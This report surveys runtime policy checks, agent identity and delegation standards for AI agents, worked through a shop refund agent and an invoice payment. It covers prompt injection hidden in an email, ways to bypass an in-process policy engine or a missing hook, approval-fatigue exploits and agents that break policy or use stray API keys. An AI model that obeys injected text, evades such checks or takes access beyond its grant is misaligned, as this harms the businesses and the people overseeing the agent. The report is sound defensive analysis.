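An attacker who knows the order number of a $150 lamp sends the shop an email. Hidden text in it instructs the agent to refund the lamp to a new bank account. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, describes how similar instructions reach agents through support tickets, documents and query results, and advises companies to build for the case where the model obeys them. Suppose that it does here. The check then has seven steps:

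1. The agent proposes an action, which is to call the refund tool with the order number, the amount of $150 and the attacker's account.
2. The software intercepts the call before the tool runs.
3. It gathers the context that the policy needs, such as the price of the order and the card that paid for it.
4. It evaluates the policy. Rule 1 doesn't apply, because the order exists and the amount is correct. Rule 2 does, because the account is not the original card.
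5. It returns the verdict "deny".
6. The program that runs the agent enforces the verdict by not calling the refund tool, and informs the agent that the request failed.
7. The software logs the proposed action, the rule and the verdict.

Some designs can also change an action instead of blocking it. In an example from OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, an agent queries a database for every field about every customer. The checking software rewrites the query to return only the names and ID numbers of at most 100 customers. The agent can continue, but it needs to be notified of the change. Otherwise, if somebody asks how many customers the company has, it might answer 100.

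The refund policy has an obvious gap because a customer who received the lamp intact can write that it arrived broken. The order exists, the amount is under $200 and the money goes to the original card, so rule 4 allows the payment. The shop loses $150 even though, according to the log, the check worked as intended.

### Microsoft's toolkit and specification

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April 2026 as free software in seven packages. One contains the policy engine, which checks each action against the company's rules before the action runs. The others handle tasks such as verifying agents' identities, signing plugins and shutting down an agent in an emergency. The toolkit connects to agent frameworks through their existing extension points, so a company can add it without rewriting its agents.

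The Agent Control Specification followed on 2 June. Microsoft wrote it because companies' existing checks were scattered. A check inside an agent's code can be strict, but a security team may not know it is there. A classifier that looks for dangerous text doesn't automatically receive information about which tool is about to run. Each framework has its own guardrails, so a company with three frameworks has to write the same rule three times. General policy engines can evaluate rules reliably, but they weren't built for agents and don't determine when an agent should consult them.

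The specification centers on a manifest, a file that lists which policy applies at which moment. The eight moments are when the agent starts and shuts down, when it receives input and returns output, and before and after each call to a model or a tool. The refund policy would apply before a tool call. Companies write the rules in Rego or Cedar, two existing languages for access policies.

At each moment, the host (the program that runs the agent) sends the policy engine a snapshot, a structured description of the situation that can include the proposed action, the user's role, earlier tool calls and any approvals. The host can also add evidence from other software, such as a classifier's estimate that an email is fraudulent. The engine returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to a person, or transform the content. If nobody is available to approve an escalated action, the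 host must block it.

Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* lists three core properties of the engine, and each has a cost:

- It is stateless, meaning it remembers nothing between checks. Companies can easily run many copies, but if the host leaves earlier refunds out of the snapshot, no rule can count them.
- It is deterministic, so the same inputs give the same verdict. The inputs include the results of classifiers and language models, however. If a model gives the same email a different fraud score the next day, the verdict can change.
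- It fails closed, which means that an error leads to a denial. A broken fraud classifier could therefore stop all refunds, which protects the shop's money but not its relations with customers.

The specification can also help prevent leaks of confidential data. The host labels data by its source, the manifest gives each tool a clearance, and a rule compares the two. This could prevent the kind of Slack leak described earlier. The host has to track the labels, which could be hard once a model has paraphrased a document or combined it with others.

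### The Agent Control Standard

The other ACS, coordinated by Zenity's staff, puts the decision in a separate program called a Guardian Agent. The standard mainly specifies the messages between the agent's platform and the Guardian. The Agent Control Standard launch announcement lists three layers. Instrument defines the points where the Guardian can intervene, Trace defines records of what the agent did, and Inspect defines an inventory of the agent's parts.

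The May draft of version 0.1.0 has 16 intervention points, called hooks. Every platform must support the six hooks for session start, session end, incoming messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's response. The other ten include hooks for storing a memory, retrieving knowledge and starting a sub-agent. The Guardian can return allow, deny, modify, ask or defer.

The draft Agent Control Standard also requires a log in which each entry contributes to a running hash, a short code computed from the data. If someone later alters an entry, the codes no longer match. But the mandatory core only recommends that the hash cover the content of each request. A shop that uses only the core might be able to prove that the agent requested a refund, but not that the logged amount is the original. To prove the amount, it would need the optional ACS-Audit extension.

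Other extensions could matter as much to the shop. ACS-Provenance records where each piece of data came from, so a Guardian could detect that the account number in a refund request came from a customer's email. ACS-Inspect gives the Guardian an inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources at the start of a session, and the Guardian can refuse a session that includes a banned model. Only a further extension, ACS-Inspect-Dynamic, reports changes during the session. "ACS-conformant" can mean that a product supports only the core, so a buyer should ask which extensions it supports.

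Under the Agent Control Standard, each Guardian's supplier chooses the language for writing policy rules and how to evaluate them. A roadmap in a copy of the Standard's repository schedules the sample Guardian for version 1 and support for "deny" and "modify" in MCP and A2A for version 3. The first release contained mostly definitions and documentation for others to build from.

### OpenEAGO and Policy Cards

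*OpenEAGO* (Rock, Urusov and Groves, 2026), from the finance foundation FINOS, covers whole workflows. Version 0.1 has six parts: contracts, planning, validation, execution, context and communication. When a client submits a request, the system finds suitable agents and draws up a plan. It then checks the plan against policy, risk and regulatory requirements, with human approval where required, before any agent carries it out.

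Checking a whole plan can reveal problems invisible in a single action. Before the first agent opens a file, a bank could see that the plan would send customer data to another country. The method suits work with predictable steps better than it suits the refunds agent, which decides what to do after reading an email that nobody had seen when the plan was approved. Rock and colleagues mention role-based and attribute-based authorization in their overview, but don't name a common language for the rules.

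A Policy Card is a file that describes what one agent may do in one setting. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) defines ten sections for the file, including rules, obligations, monitoring, performance targets and links to frameworks such as NIST's. Each rule specifies a subject, an action, a resource, a condition and whether to allow the action, deny it or require escalation. A company can grant an exception but must record who approved it, why, and when it expires. An auditor can compare two versions of a card to see what changed.

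Mavračić leaves enforcement to other software, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, but also suggests that agents could read and enforce their own cards. Self-enforcement has the same weakness as a rule in the agent's instructions, because an attacker who manipulates the model may also manipulate how it applies the card.

| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves to the implementer |
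|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit (April 2026) | Working software for policy checks, identity, logs and emergency shutdown | The rules; making sure that every tool call goes through the engine |
| Agent Control Specification (June 2026) | Eight check points, the form of the policy's input, five verdicts, denial on error | The rules; a complete snapshot; data labels; enforcement |
| Agent Control Standard (May 2026) | Messages between agent and Guardian, 16 hooks, five verdicts, a session log | The Guardian; the rules and their language |
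| OpenEAGO (March 2026) | The stages of a workflow, with a check before execution | The rules and the conditions for human approval |
| Policy Cards (October 2025) | A format for rules, exceptions, evidence and targets | Interception and enforcement |

### Whether a policy can move between them

Microsoft calls its specification portable, mainly in the sense that one manifest works across programming languages and agent frameworks. In its example, a Python program and a Node program load the same manifest, and both block an email to an address outside the company. Moving a policy to one of the other four designs is harder.

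The shop could write its refund rules in Rego and have a Guardian evaluate them, since the Standard allows any language. A developer would first have to rename the fields that the rules read, because the two formats describe a tool call differently. The developer would also have to translate the verdicts. Microsoft's "transform" roughly matches the Standard's "modify", and "escalate" matches "ask", but the Standard has no "warn" and Microsoft has no "defer". The Standard also has no hook for rules that run before or after a model call, while Microsoft has no separate check point for storing a memory or starting a sub-agent.

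The refund policy would probably still work after the move, because it only needs a check before a tool call. A policy on what agents may remember would need more work. A Policy Card would need a program to convert its conditions into a language that an engine can run.

Even Microsoft's own versions differ in how a policy removes sensitive text. The original specification attached "effects" to a verdict, while the toolkit's version replaces them with a separate "transform" verdict. A policy that uses effects therefore needs editing before it runs in the toolkit.

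Some companies are building converters. Geordie, which sells agent security software, lets customers write a policy in its product and export it to Microsoft's format. Records of decisions may be easier to share than policies. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) describes a system that accepts the toolkit's records of decisions and approvals but makes the final decision itself.

### Two specifications called ACS

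The Agent Control Standard and the Agent Control Specification appeared six days apart. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), published on the day of Microsoft's launch, described the Standard as the first open specification of its kind under the MIT licence. Fogel writes for Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the Standard. Microsoft's toolkit had been available under the same licence since April, so the description is accurate only if a toolkit doesn't count as a specification.

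There is no evidence that either group copied the other's name. Microsoft is unlikely to have written its specification in response to the Standard, because the *Agent Control Specification* quotes IBM, KPMG and others on their experience with it, some of whom mention using it in a private preview. The Standard probably shares an origin with OWASP's older Agent Observability Standard, because an early version of the Standard's introduction is almost identical to the OWASP introduction, apart from the name.

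That would make OWASP a suitable host for the Standard. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced the donation as a way to extend its guidance towards enforcement, and did not mention a merger with Microsoft's specification. The two therefore still compete under the same abbreviation, and a buyer who reads "supports ACS" in a brochure has to ask which one the vendor means.

Microsoft also said in April that it wanted to move its toolkit to a foundation. Agent Governance Toolkit's *LFAI Proposal* proposes that LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, host the toolkit, and also mentions proposals to OWASP and the Agentic AI Foundation. The specification's documentation doesn't mention a transfer. Meanwhile, Microsoft is selling related functions in Foundry, its commercial platform for agents, where *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026), from November,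 advertises runtime guardrails and agent controls.

The available adoption figures measure developers' interest. Beam's *microsoft/agent-governance-toolkit* listed 6,300 stars and 155 contributors for the toolkit on GitHub around May 2026. The proposal to LF AI & Data reported more than 9,400 copies made in 14 days, but only four outside contributors. OpenEAGO had 14 stars in late March, less than three weeks after the date on version 0.1. A star is only a bookmark, and automated systems can make many copies, so none of these numbers shows how many companies use a design to control real agents.

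### Speed and error rates

Almost all the published measurements come from Microsoft's tests of its own toolkit. The Agent Governance Toolkit README reports a median of 0.012 milliseconds to evaluate one rule and 0.029 milliseconds for 100 rules. Enforcement takes 0.091 milliseconds. Microsoft (2026) ran the tests on a development workstation, mostly with 10,000 repetitions each.

At launch, Microsoft advertised a time below 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of actions. This is plausible for evaluating rules but may not hold for enforcement, where half of the actions take at least 0.091 milliseconds.

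Microsoft acknowledges a larger qualification, which is that the advertised figure covers only rule evaluation. When agents on different machines exchange messages, checking a signature adds 1 to 3 milliseconds, looking up a trust score adds up to 1, and the network adds 1 to 10. The first contact between two agents adds another 10 to 50. A first message could therefore take about 64 milliseconds in the worst of these cases. A call to a language model takes much longer, about a second by Microsoft's comparison. Speed is a poor reason to avoid simple rules, but a policy that asks a second language model to judge each action could double the waiting time.

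The main figure on errors comes from an internal Microsoft test reported in PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*. Agents violated the policy in 26.67% of cases with only safety instructions in the prompt, and in none with the toolkit. PolicyLayer, which sells policy controls for agents, treats the result as strong support for fixed rules.

The result supports fixed rules over prompts, but it is weaker evidence of safety. The smallest test that could give a rate of 26.67% is one with 4 violations in 15 cases. If Microsoft ran only 15 cases, finding no violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The test also counts only breaches of the written policy as violations. The false claim about the broken lamp would not count, so a shop could have no violations and still lose money to such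 claims. The figures don't show how often the toolkit blocked legitimate actions.

The other designs have no comparable measurements. Mavračić sets targets for his example cards, such as violations in no more than 1% of payment attempts over 30 days, but these targets aren't measurements of how an agent performed.

Companies can test their own systems in the meantime. In *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) built a small insurance-claims agent on Microsoft Foundry and wrote five drills for it, which mark each check as a pass, a fail or a gap. He drew on practitioners' suggestions, including one to revoke an agent's access while a second agent working for it has a tool call waiting, and check whether the call goes through. A drill like this tests the whole system, including the host, while Microsoft's speed tests cover only parts of it.

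### What rules cannot see

A rule checks an action and whatever context the host supplies. If one customer lies about a broken lamp and another truthfully reports one, the agent proposes the same payment in both cases, so a rule based on the order, the card and the amount treats them alike.

One response is to record what the agent is supposed to be doing. The Standard has an optional field for the intent of a session, which can't change once it is set. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes a related design, Intent-Governed Access Control, which turns a trusted person's request into a short-lived certificate and limits the agent's tools to those the request needs. If an employee asks for a summary of an invoice, the agent can't pay the invoice, even if the invoice contains instructions to do so. This would stop many injected instructions, but it does much less for the refunds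 agent, whose job is to pay money at the request of strangers.

The shop could also use a classifier or a language model to estimate whether a claim is honest and feed the estimate into a rule. This can catch some lies, but it brings back the errors that fixed rules were supposed to avoid.

Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that checks on single actions are necessary but that some questions depend on the order of events. It proposes a second assessment over longer records. In the lamp example, an attacker with access to the customer's card could get the agent to refund the same $150 order five times. Each refund passes the policy because rule 1 compares only the current refund with the price.

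A running total solves this problem. For example, PolicyLayer shows a policy that limits a single charge to $500 and the day's charges to $10,000. But someone has to keep the total. Microsoft's engine keeps no record of earlier actions, so the host must supply it. The Standard keeps a record of each session, but five emails may start five sessions, so the Guardian would need a count across all of them.

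Caps are useful because they work without any knowledge of the purpose of an agent's actions. If the shop limits the agent to $2,000 of refunds a day, it can't lose more than that daily through the refund tool, even to an attack nobody predicted. PolicyLayer concedes that fixed rules miss new kinds of attack, and recommends fixed rules for known limits such as spending. A cap is also easy to explain to a manager, who can decide how much the shop is willing to risk losing.

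Similarly, the log can record that the engine allowed a refund without recording whether the customer received it. Microsoft says it is building checks that run after an action and record whether it succeeded, failed or had an unknown result.

### Getting around the check

A check is useful only if the agent can't avoid it. *AgentKernel* (2026) criticises the toolkit because its policy engine runs in the same process as the agent. A compromised agent, or other code in that process, could change the policy, skip the check or call a tool directly. *AgentKernel* presents a rival system that puts the checks in a separate program that controls all access to models, tools and storage.

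How much this matters depends on the agent. If the refunds agent can only read email, look up orders and request payments, an injected instruction has no obvious way to alter the policy engine. A coding agent that can run any command in the same process is far more dangerous. Microsoft replies in general terms that no single layer of security is enough, and the toolkit includes others, such as restricted execution and an emergency stop.

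Under the Standard, a separate Guardian makes the decision instead of the agent, but the agent's platform still has to send the Guardian a message before each action. If a developer adds a new payment tool and forgets to include the hook, the Guardian can't check payments made with that tool. Aviatrix, a partner in Microsoft's preview that sells network firewalls, proposes enforcing the rules in the network, which the agent doesn't control. More simply, the shop can also set the $200 limit in the payment system, which would refuse a larger refund however the request arrived.

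### When rules conflict

Many people write rules in a large company, and their rules can contradict each other. Mavračić's example card for a bank's payments agent contains two rules that can conflict. One allows a payment of up to 2,000 to a known payee when the customer has passed identity checks and the risk score is low. The other requires escalation when the customer's location looks wrong. A payment of £400 can meet the conditions of both, and the rules as printed don't settle whether the agent should make the payment or escalate it.

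The rules may also leave gaps. A £5,000 payment to a known payee, with a low risk score and nothing suspicious about it, is too large for the rule that allows payments but doesn't trigger the printed rules for escalation or denial. Mavračić prints only a selection of the rules, so another may cover this case. The card's validator checks dates, required fields and permitted effects, but his list of checks includes none for overlaps or gaps.

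Mavračić proposes priorities for settling conflicts between ethical obligations and performance goals. A similar ordering could settle the payment conflict, for example by applying the strictest verdict. The refund policy avoids such conflicts because it applies the first rule that matches, and its last rule covers everything else. But the result then depends on the order of the rules. If someone moved rule 3 to the top, a $500 refund to an attacker's account would go to a person for approval instead of being denied.

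Microsoft attaches one policy to each check point, and the toolkit merges manifests from different folders before the engine sees them. People still have to agree on what the merged policy should contain. The finance department may want every refund over $50 reviewed, while customer service wants refunds of up to $200 paid quickly. The consultancy Rubinlake, in its assessment *Agent Governance Toolkit*, expects that most teams will find it takes more effort to decide who owns the policies than to run the engine. It also advises them to plan for changes even in minor releases.

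### Approval fatigue

People have limited attention, so asking a person may not fully fill the gaps that rules leave. Suppose the shop's agent handles 500 refunds a day and someone has to approve each one. At two minutes per request, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours a day, the work of more than two full-time employees. If one request in 500 is fraudulent, an employee who approves everything without reading the requests will be right 99.8% of the time.

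People who receive too many approval requests begin to approve them out of habit, a problem called approval fatigue. Microsoft's red team exploited it in the tests described earlier. Yet Microsoft lists human approval as the toolkit feature that addresses OWASP's entry on people who trust an agent too much. The toolkit adds "quorum logic", which requires several people to agree. With a quorum, deceiving one careless employee is not enough, but the number of requests multiplies, and each approver may rely on the others to read them.

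A threshold reduces the load. If 4% of refunds are over $200, the shop's employees get 20 requests a day and spend about 40 minutes on them. An attacker who guesses the threshold can ask for $190, so the threshold works best with a daily cap.

Mavračić suggests measuring whether an agent's requests for human review are warranted. In his card for a medical triage agent, clinicians should later judge 90% of escalations to have been warranted. This target discourages a company from having the agent send every case to a person as a precaution. The company also needs to measure how often the agent fails to escalate a case when it should, because an agent that escalated only one obvious emergency a month would score 100% on the first measure.

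Approvals can also go out of date. For example, an employee approves a $350 refund at nine for a missing parcel, the courier delivers the parcel at eleven, and the agent pays the refund at noon. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the approval with the current facts at the moment the software dispatches the action. Here, the software would detect the delivery and request approval again, which adds a request but for a clear reason.

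*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes reducing approvals in stages. Its example is a customer service agent for email, much like the shop's. People first make the decisions with the agent's help, then review its work, and finally step in only for cases that the policy marks as risky. Fixed rules handle clear prohibitions, and a language model assesses ambiguous cases. The example is an illustration and wasn't tested. The agent moves to the next stage once it has proved reliable, which is a sensible condition for ordinary mistakes. But months of honest email show little about how the agent will respond to an attacker, so the shop should also send it hostile messages before removing an approval.

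## Standards for agent identity and delegated authority

Many policy rules depend on which agent proposed an action and which person the agent works for. If several agents and employees share an account, the software that checks these rules can't determine either. Standards for agent identity address this problem. Most build on OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, which companies already use to manage access by people and ordinary software.

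These standards work fairly well for one agent inside one company, but less well when an agent passes a task to another agent, especially one at a different company.

### Why a shared login hides who acted

Suppose a company has a service account (a login that belongs to a system instead of a person) called finance-ops. Two accountants, an invoice agent and a purchasing agent all use its password. A $9,000 payment goes to the wrong supplier, and the log records only that finance-ops made it at 10:42. The company can't tell whether an accountant mistyped a number or an agent followed instructions hidden in an invoice. If an agent did it, the log doesn't show which one, or who requested the payment. The company also can't block only the faulty agent, because changing the password locks out all four users.

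An agent that uses a person's login causes similar confusion. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' credentials to search email and documents before mergers, and that insurers' agents have decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. The logs attribute this work to the partners and adjusters. The foundation, a nonprofit that maintains OpenID Connect, got these accounts from members of its group on AI identity. It gives no figures, so the accounts don't show how common the practice is.

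Letting agents use employees' logins also makes stolen accounts harder to detect. Security software often identifies a stolen account by its unusual behaviour, such as thousands of requests at night. If an agent routinely does the same with an employee's login, a thief's requests no longer stand out.

Many agents connect to other services with an API key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo dated 27 August 2026, explains that such a key doesn't prove identity and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may find and use a key left there for another purpose.

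### One agent, from identity to revocation

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and lend it a small part of a person's authority. Suppose Priya, a purchasing manager, wants an agent to pay a $1,200 invoice from a paper supplier.

A company first has to decide what counts as one agent. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) distinguishes a piece of software from one running copy of it. If a company runs 40 copies of its invoice agent, it can't tell from the software's name which copy made a payment. Two copies may also have different instructions and behave differently, and the OpenID Foundation notes that current systems have no standard way to represent these differences.

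The agent then has to authenticate, or prove its identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) covers this step for running software. According to Forkast, a SPIFFE system issues a short-lived identity document based on what the software is and where it runs. The agent can therefore prove its identity without storing a password that someone might steal.

SPIFFE identifies the agent but not Priya, so the company uses OpenID Connect to identify her. When she logs in, the company's identity provider gives the application a signed token containing her identity, so other software can rely on that login instead of asking for her password again.

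OAuth lets Priya authorize the agent without giving it her password. An authorization server issues an access token that specifies what the agent may do, at which service and until when, and the agent presents this token with each request. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper, describes OAuth as the primary method for authorizing agents under MCP. Companies that connect their agents through MCP can therefore already use such tokens.

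The permissions in OAuth tokens are often broad categories, such as "make payments". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can limit a token to one payment of $1,200 to a paper supplier. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), requires the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. DPoP doesn't help if an attacker's email manipulates the agent into misusing its own token, because the agent signs that request too. The narrow permission still helps, since the token only authorizes the payment to the paper supplier.

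A token's lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group have found companies storing tokens that last four months, and the group recommends minutes for most agent operations. A thief who steals a four-month token at a random moment can use it for two months on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. The drawback of short lifetimes is that all agents lose access within minutes if the authorization server fails.

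For accountability, the token and the log should each identify both the agent and Priya. The log entry would then show that invoice agent 17 paid $1,200 on Priya's behalf, not just that Priya paid it.

Finally, a company that retires an agent has to revoke its access everywhere. SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting identities across systems, can automate this. Tokens already in use are harder to cancel. Many services check a token's signature without contacting the server that issued it, so they keep accepting the token until it expires.

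### A payment that passes through two agents

Now suppose that Priya's assistant, agent A, passes the invoice to agent B, which an outside accounting firm runs, and that B instructs a payment service. Ideally the authority shrinks at each step and the record of it grows:

| Step | Permission passed on | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Priya to agent A | Pay approved invoices, up to $5,000 today | A acts for Priya |
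| Agent A to agent B | Pay this invoice, up to $1,200, within ten minutes | B acts for Priya, at A's request |
| Agent B to the payment service | Make one payment of $1,200 to the paper supplier, within two minutes | B pays for Priya, through A |

The record can disappear at any of these steps. If Priya gives A her password, the payment appears to come directly from her. If A forwards its own token to B, B can spend up to $5,000, and the payment service attributes the payment to A. A company can prevent this by issuing tokens that name their intended recipient, as long as the payment service checks the name.

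At the third step, B might use the accounting firm's own account with the payment service. The service then has a record of B but not of Priya or A. The OpenID Foundation describes the same outcome for a chain of four agents and people, where the final service may receive only the name "Agent D". Using the firm's account is also a security problem, because the account may have permission to pay bills for 200 clients. An attacker who gets B to accept one false request can use that permission without stealing any credential. Security engineers call an agent in B's position a "confused deputy".

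OAuth can already carry part of the record. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published an extension called Token Exchange. It lets B trade the token it received for a new one that names Priya as the person, B as the current actor and A as an earlier actor. But the extension requires services to ignore earlier actors when they decide whether to grant access. The payment service could log A's name but couldn't use A's history of errors as a reason to refuse the payment.

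Older technology can also interrupt the delegation chain. On an IETF mailing list, the engineer Kieran Sweeney asked how delegation should work when one step uses cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. If the payment service accepts only API keys, B may receive a complete record of Priya's authority but have no standard way to pass it on.

*Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) describes two further difficulties that arise when delegation crosses from one company to another. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. The first difficulty is trust, because the payment service has to evaluate a token from Priya's company, with which it may have no agreement.

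The second difficulty is verifying that the authority shrank. Suppose the accounting firm's server mistakenly issues B a token for $12,000. The signature is valid, and nothing in the token shows that A passed on only $1,200. With most existing tokens, the payment service has to trust that the issuer applied the limit correctly. In a stronger design, A's signed limit would stay attached to B's token, so the payment service could compare the two.

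A complete record reduces privacy. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline that received the full instruction would learn far more than it needs to sell a ticket. If several services received the same identifier for the traveller, they could also combine what they know. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. In Priya's case, the payment service could receive a reference number that only her company can link to her, and ask for her name if there is a dispute.

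### Why NIST still treats delegation as an open question

Booth and colleagues published their concept paper in February 2026 to prepare a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. They seek public input on delegation rather than offering companies a method to adopt. They ask how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, how an agent can prove it has this authority, and how to tie its actions to a human authorization so that nobody can later deny it.

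The question is open partly because the relevant specifications are unfinished. In their August post, Fisher and Galluzzo write that one specification, Transaction Tokens, is still "looking at ways" to carry authority along a chain of people and agents while narrowing it at each step. They are more confident about the basics, and write that companies can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions.

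Agents' unpredictability makes the problem harder. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can grant an agent the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. Paying one invoice needs one permission, but if Priya asks an agent to organise an office move, neither she nor the agent knows at the start which suppliers, calendars and contracts it will need. Granting broad access at the outset gives up much of the protection of narrow tokens, while having the agent request each permission separately risks approval fatigue.

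Combining data can also create a permission problem that isn't visible in any single token. For example, Priya may be allowed to see a list of job grades and a list of salary ranges, but an agent with access to both could estimate each colleague's pay, which the company doesn't want her to see. Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of such combined answers.

The first phase of the project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It might still cover an agent from an accounting firm under contract, but not one from an unknown supplier. NIST is therefore starting with the easier case, where one company controls the agents and the systems they use. This is sensible for a laboratory demonstration, but companies that deal with each other's agents will have to wait for answers or devise their own.

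The project has moved slowly but attracted a lot of interest. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference session, reports more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which were still a draft when the August post recommended them. The next post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), was published on 27 October and sets out ten tenets, though a blog post has less weight than a formal NIST guideline.

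The web page for NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* project still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments" in mid-November. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies have had to use instead of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The centre has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. Its planned demonstration should show companies how to combine existing standards, but the project isn't meant to produce the standards that are missing.

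### Who is working on the missing parts

The missing standards have to come mainly from the IETF, the FIDO Alliance and the OpenID Foundation. Their projects address different steps of Priya's payment, so they overlap less than readers might expect from the number of names.

**Priya's instruction to agent A** is closest to the work of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords. On 28 April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on agent authentication, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. The group aims to let people authorize agents without handing over their credentials, and to let services verify that an agent is acting for a real user within set limits. A separate group, chaired by Mastercard and Visa staff, is writing payment specifications, starting from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.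 These would give banks and shops a shared record of what the user authorized.

This work matters most for consumers. A company can require its own agents to use SPIFFE, but an online shop can't control the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell them from people. Fisher and Galluzzo said in August that FIDO's work on agents was "still in early phases". They also warned that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is just as easy.

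The IETF is largely responsible for standardizing the steps between agents. Its OAuth working group and its workload identity group, WIMSE, met jointly in San Francisco in November. According to Flanagan, they discussed whether OAuth's identifiers refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The answer affects what a service should learn about an agent that creates a temporary sub-agent for part of a task.

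The IETF has made less progress on reconstructing a chain of delegation after something goes wrong. In May, Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) requested a session to discuss a new working group on the subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the proposal's history, but a session on AUDIT took place at the November meeting. Such sessions test whether a topic has enough support for a working group, so a finished standard is probably a long way off. A related draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), proposes linked records that would let an investigator follow a task from the user's intent to the final action. Such records could help explain an error such as a wrong payment, but they would not prevent it.

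The OpenID Foundation proposes its OpenID Federation standard for establishing **trust between companies**. Organisations publish signed information about their keys and services, and bodies that others already trust vouch for them. The payment service could then check Priya's company through a chain of signatures, without a separate agreement. The foundation recommends that a service reject a request when this check fails, instead of falling back on an old list of approved partners. It was recommending its own standard to NIST, but it acknowledged that the standard doesn't protect against prompt injection or replace policy checks.

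Another of the foundation's specifications, AuthZEN, links identity to those policy checks by giving services a standard way to query a separate policy engine about whether to allow a request. A company could use it to apply the same rules to people and agents, with the agent's identity as one of the inputs.

### Whether identity standards are converging faster

Standards for agent identity seem to be converging faster than the risk lists or the specifications for policy checks, at least on the basics. NIST and the OpenID Foundation both start from OAuth and recommend separate identities for agents and short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly recommends unique, short-lived identities, revocation and audit trails. There is no comparable agreement on policy checks, where two competing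 specifications are both called ACS.

The main reason for extending existing standards to agents is that companies already use them. A company that uses OAuth for its employees' applications already has the servers, trained staff and supplier contracts, so adding agents to that system is cheaper than replacing it.

Identity standards also depend more on agreement with outsiders than policy engines do. A token is useful only if the service that receives it can read it and trusts the issuer, so few services would accept agents from a supplier that invented its own format. A company can use any policy engine because nobody outside needs to understand its rules.

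The agreement arose partly from the same people talking to each other. Fisher and Galluzzo based their August post on comments on the concept paper and on conversations with the industry, so the post doesn't independently confirm the industry's recommendations. This matters less for a technical format than for a list of risks, because a format becomes more useful as more people adopt it, while wide acceptance doesn't make a list correct.

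Standards for delegation have converged less. Transaction Tokens, WIMSE, Verifiable Intent and various individual drafts each cover part of the problem. They may fit together, but nobody has yet shown Priya's payment working across three organisations with products that companies can buy.

Companies are also well behind the documents in practice. Identity teams told the OpenID Foundation that they get days, not months, to connect an agent to company systems, so they reuse the API keys they already have. Sometimes API keys are the only option. In March, most companies that sell access to language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them for direct access. A customer that wanted to keep those keys away from its agents had to run an extra gateway to hold the keys.

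## NIST's profiles and control overlays for agents

NIST's identity project is part of a wider effort to adapt its general guidance on AI and security to agents. Most of the agent versions are unfinished, although most of the general guidance is complete. By early December 2026, there was still no sign of a NIST profile or control overlay for agents, and a university and several other organisations had begun writing substitutes.

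### The four functions and how a profile adapts them

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework sorts a company's work on AI risk into four functions:

- **Govern** covers policies, responsibilities and the authority to make decisions.
- **Map** means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** means testing the system and tracking the risks.
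- **Manage** means deciding which risks to act on, and acting.

Each function contains a list of outcomes, 72 in all. One outcome under Manage is that somebody has the responsibility and the means to switch off a system that doesn't behave as intended. This is simple for a system that scores loan applications, because the bank can stop using the scores and have employees assess the applications. Priya's invoice agent is harder to switch off, because it may be halfway through a payment and may already have passed other invoices to the accounting firm's agent.

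A profile for agents would keep the outcome and add what it requires in such cases. For example, it could specify who may stop an agent in the middle of a task and whether agents working for it must stop too. NIST published a profile of this kind for generative AI in July 2024. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions under the framework's outcomes. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page from 2017, also lists a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, but that profile would adapt the framework to a group of industries, not to agents.

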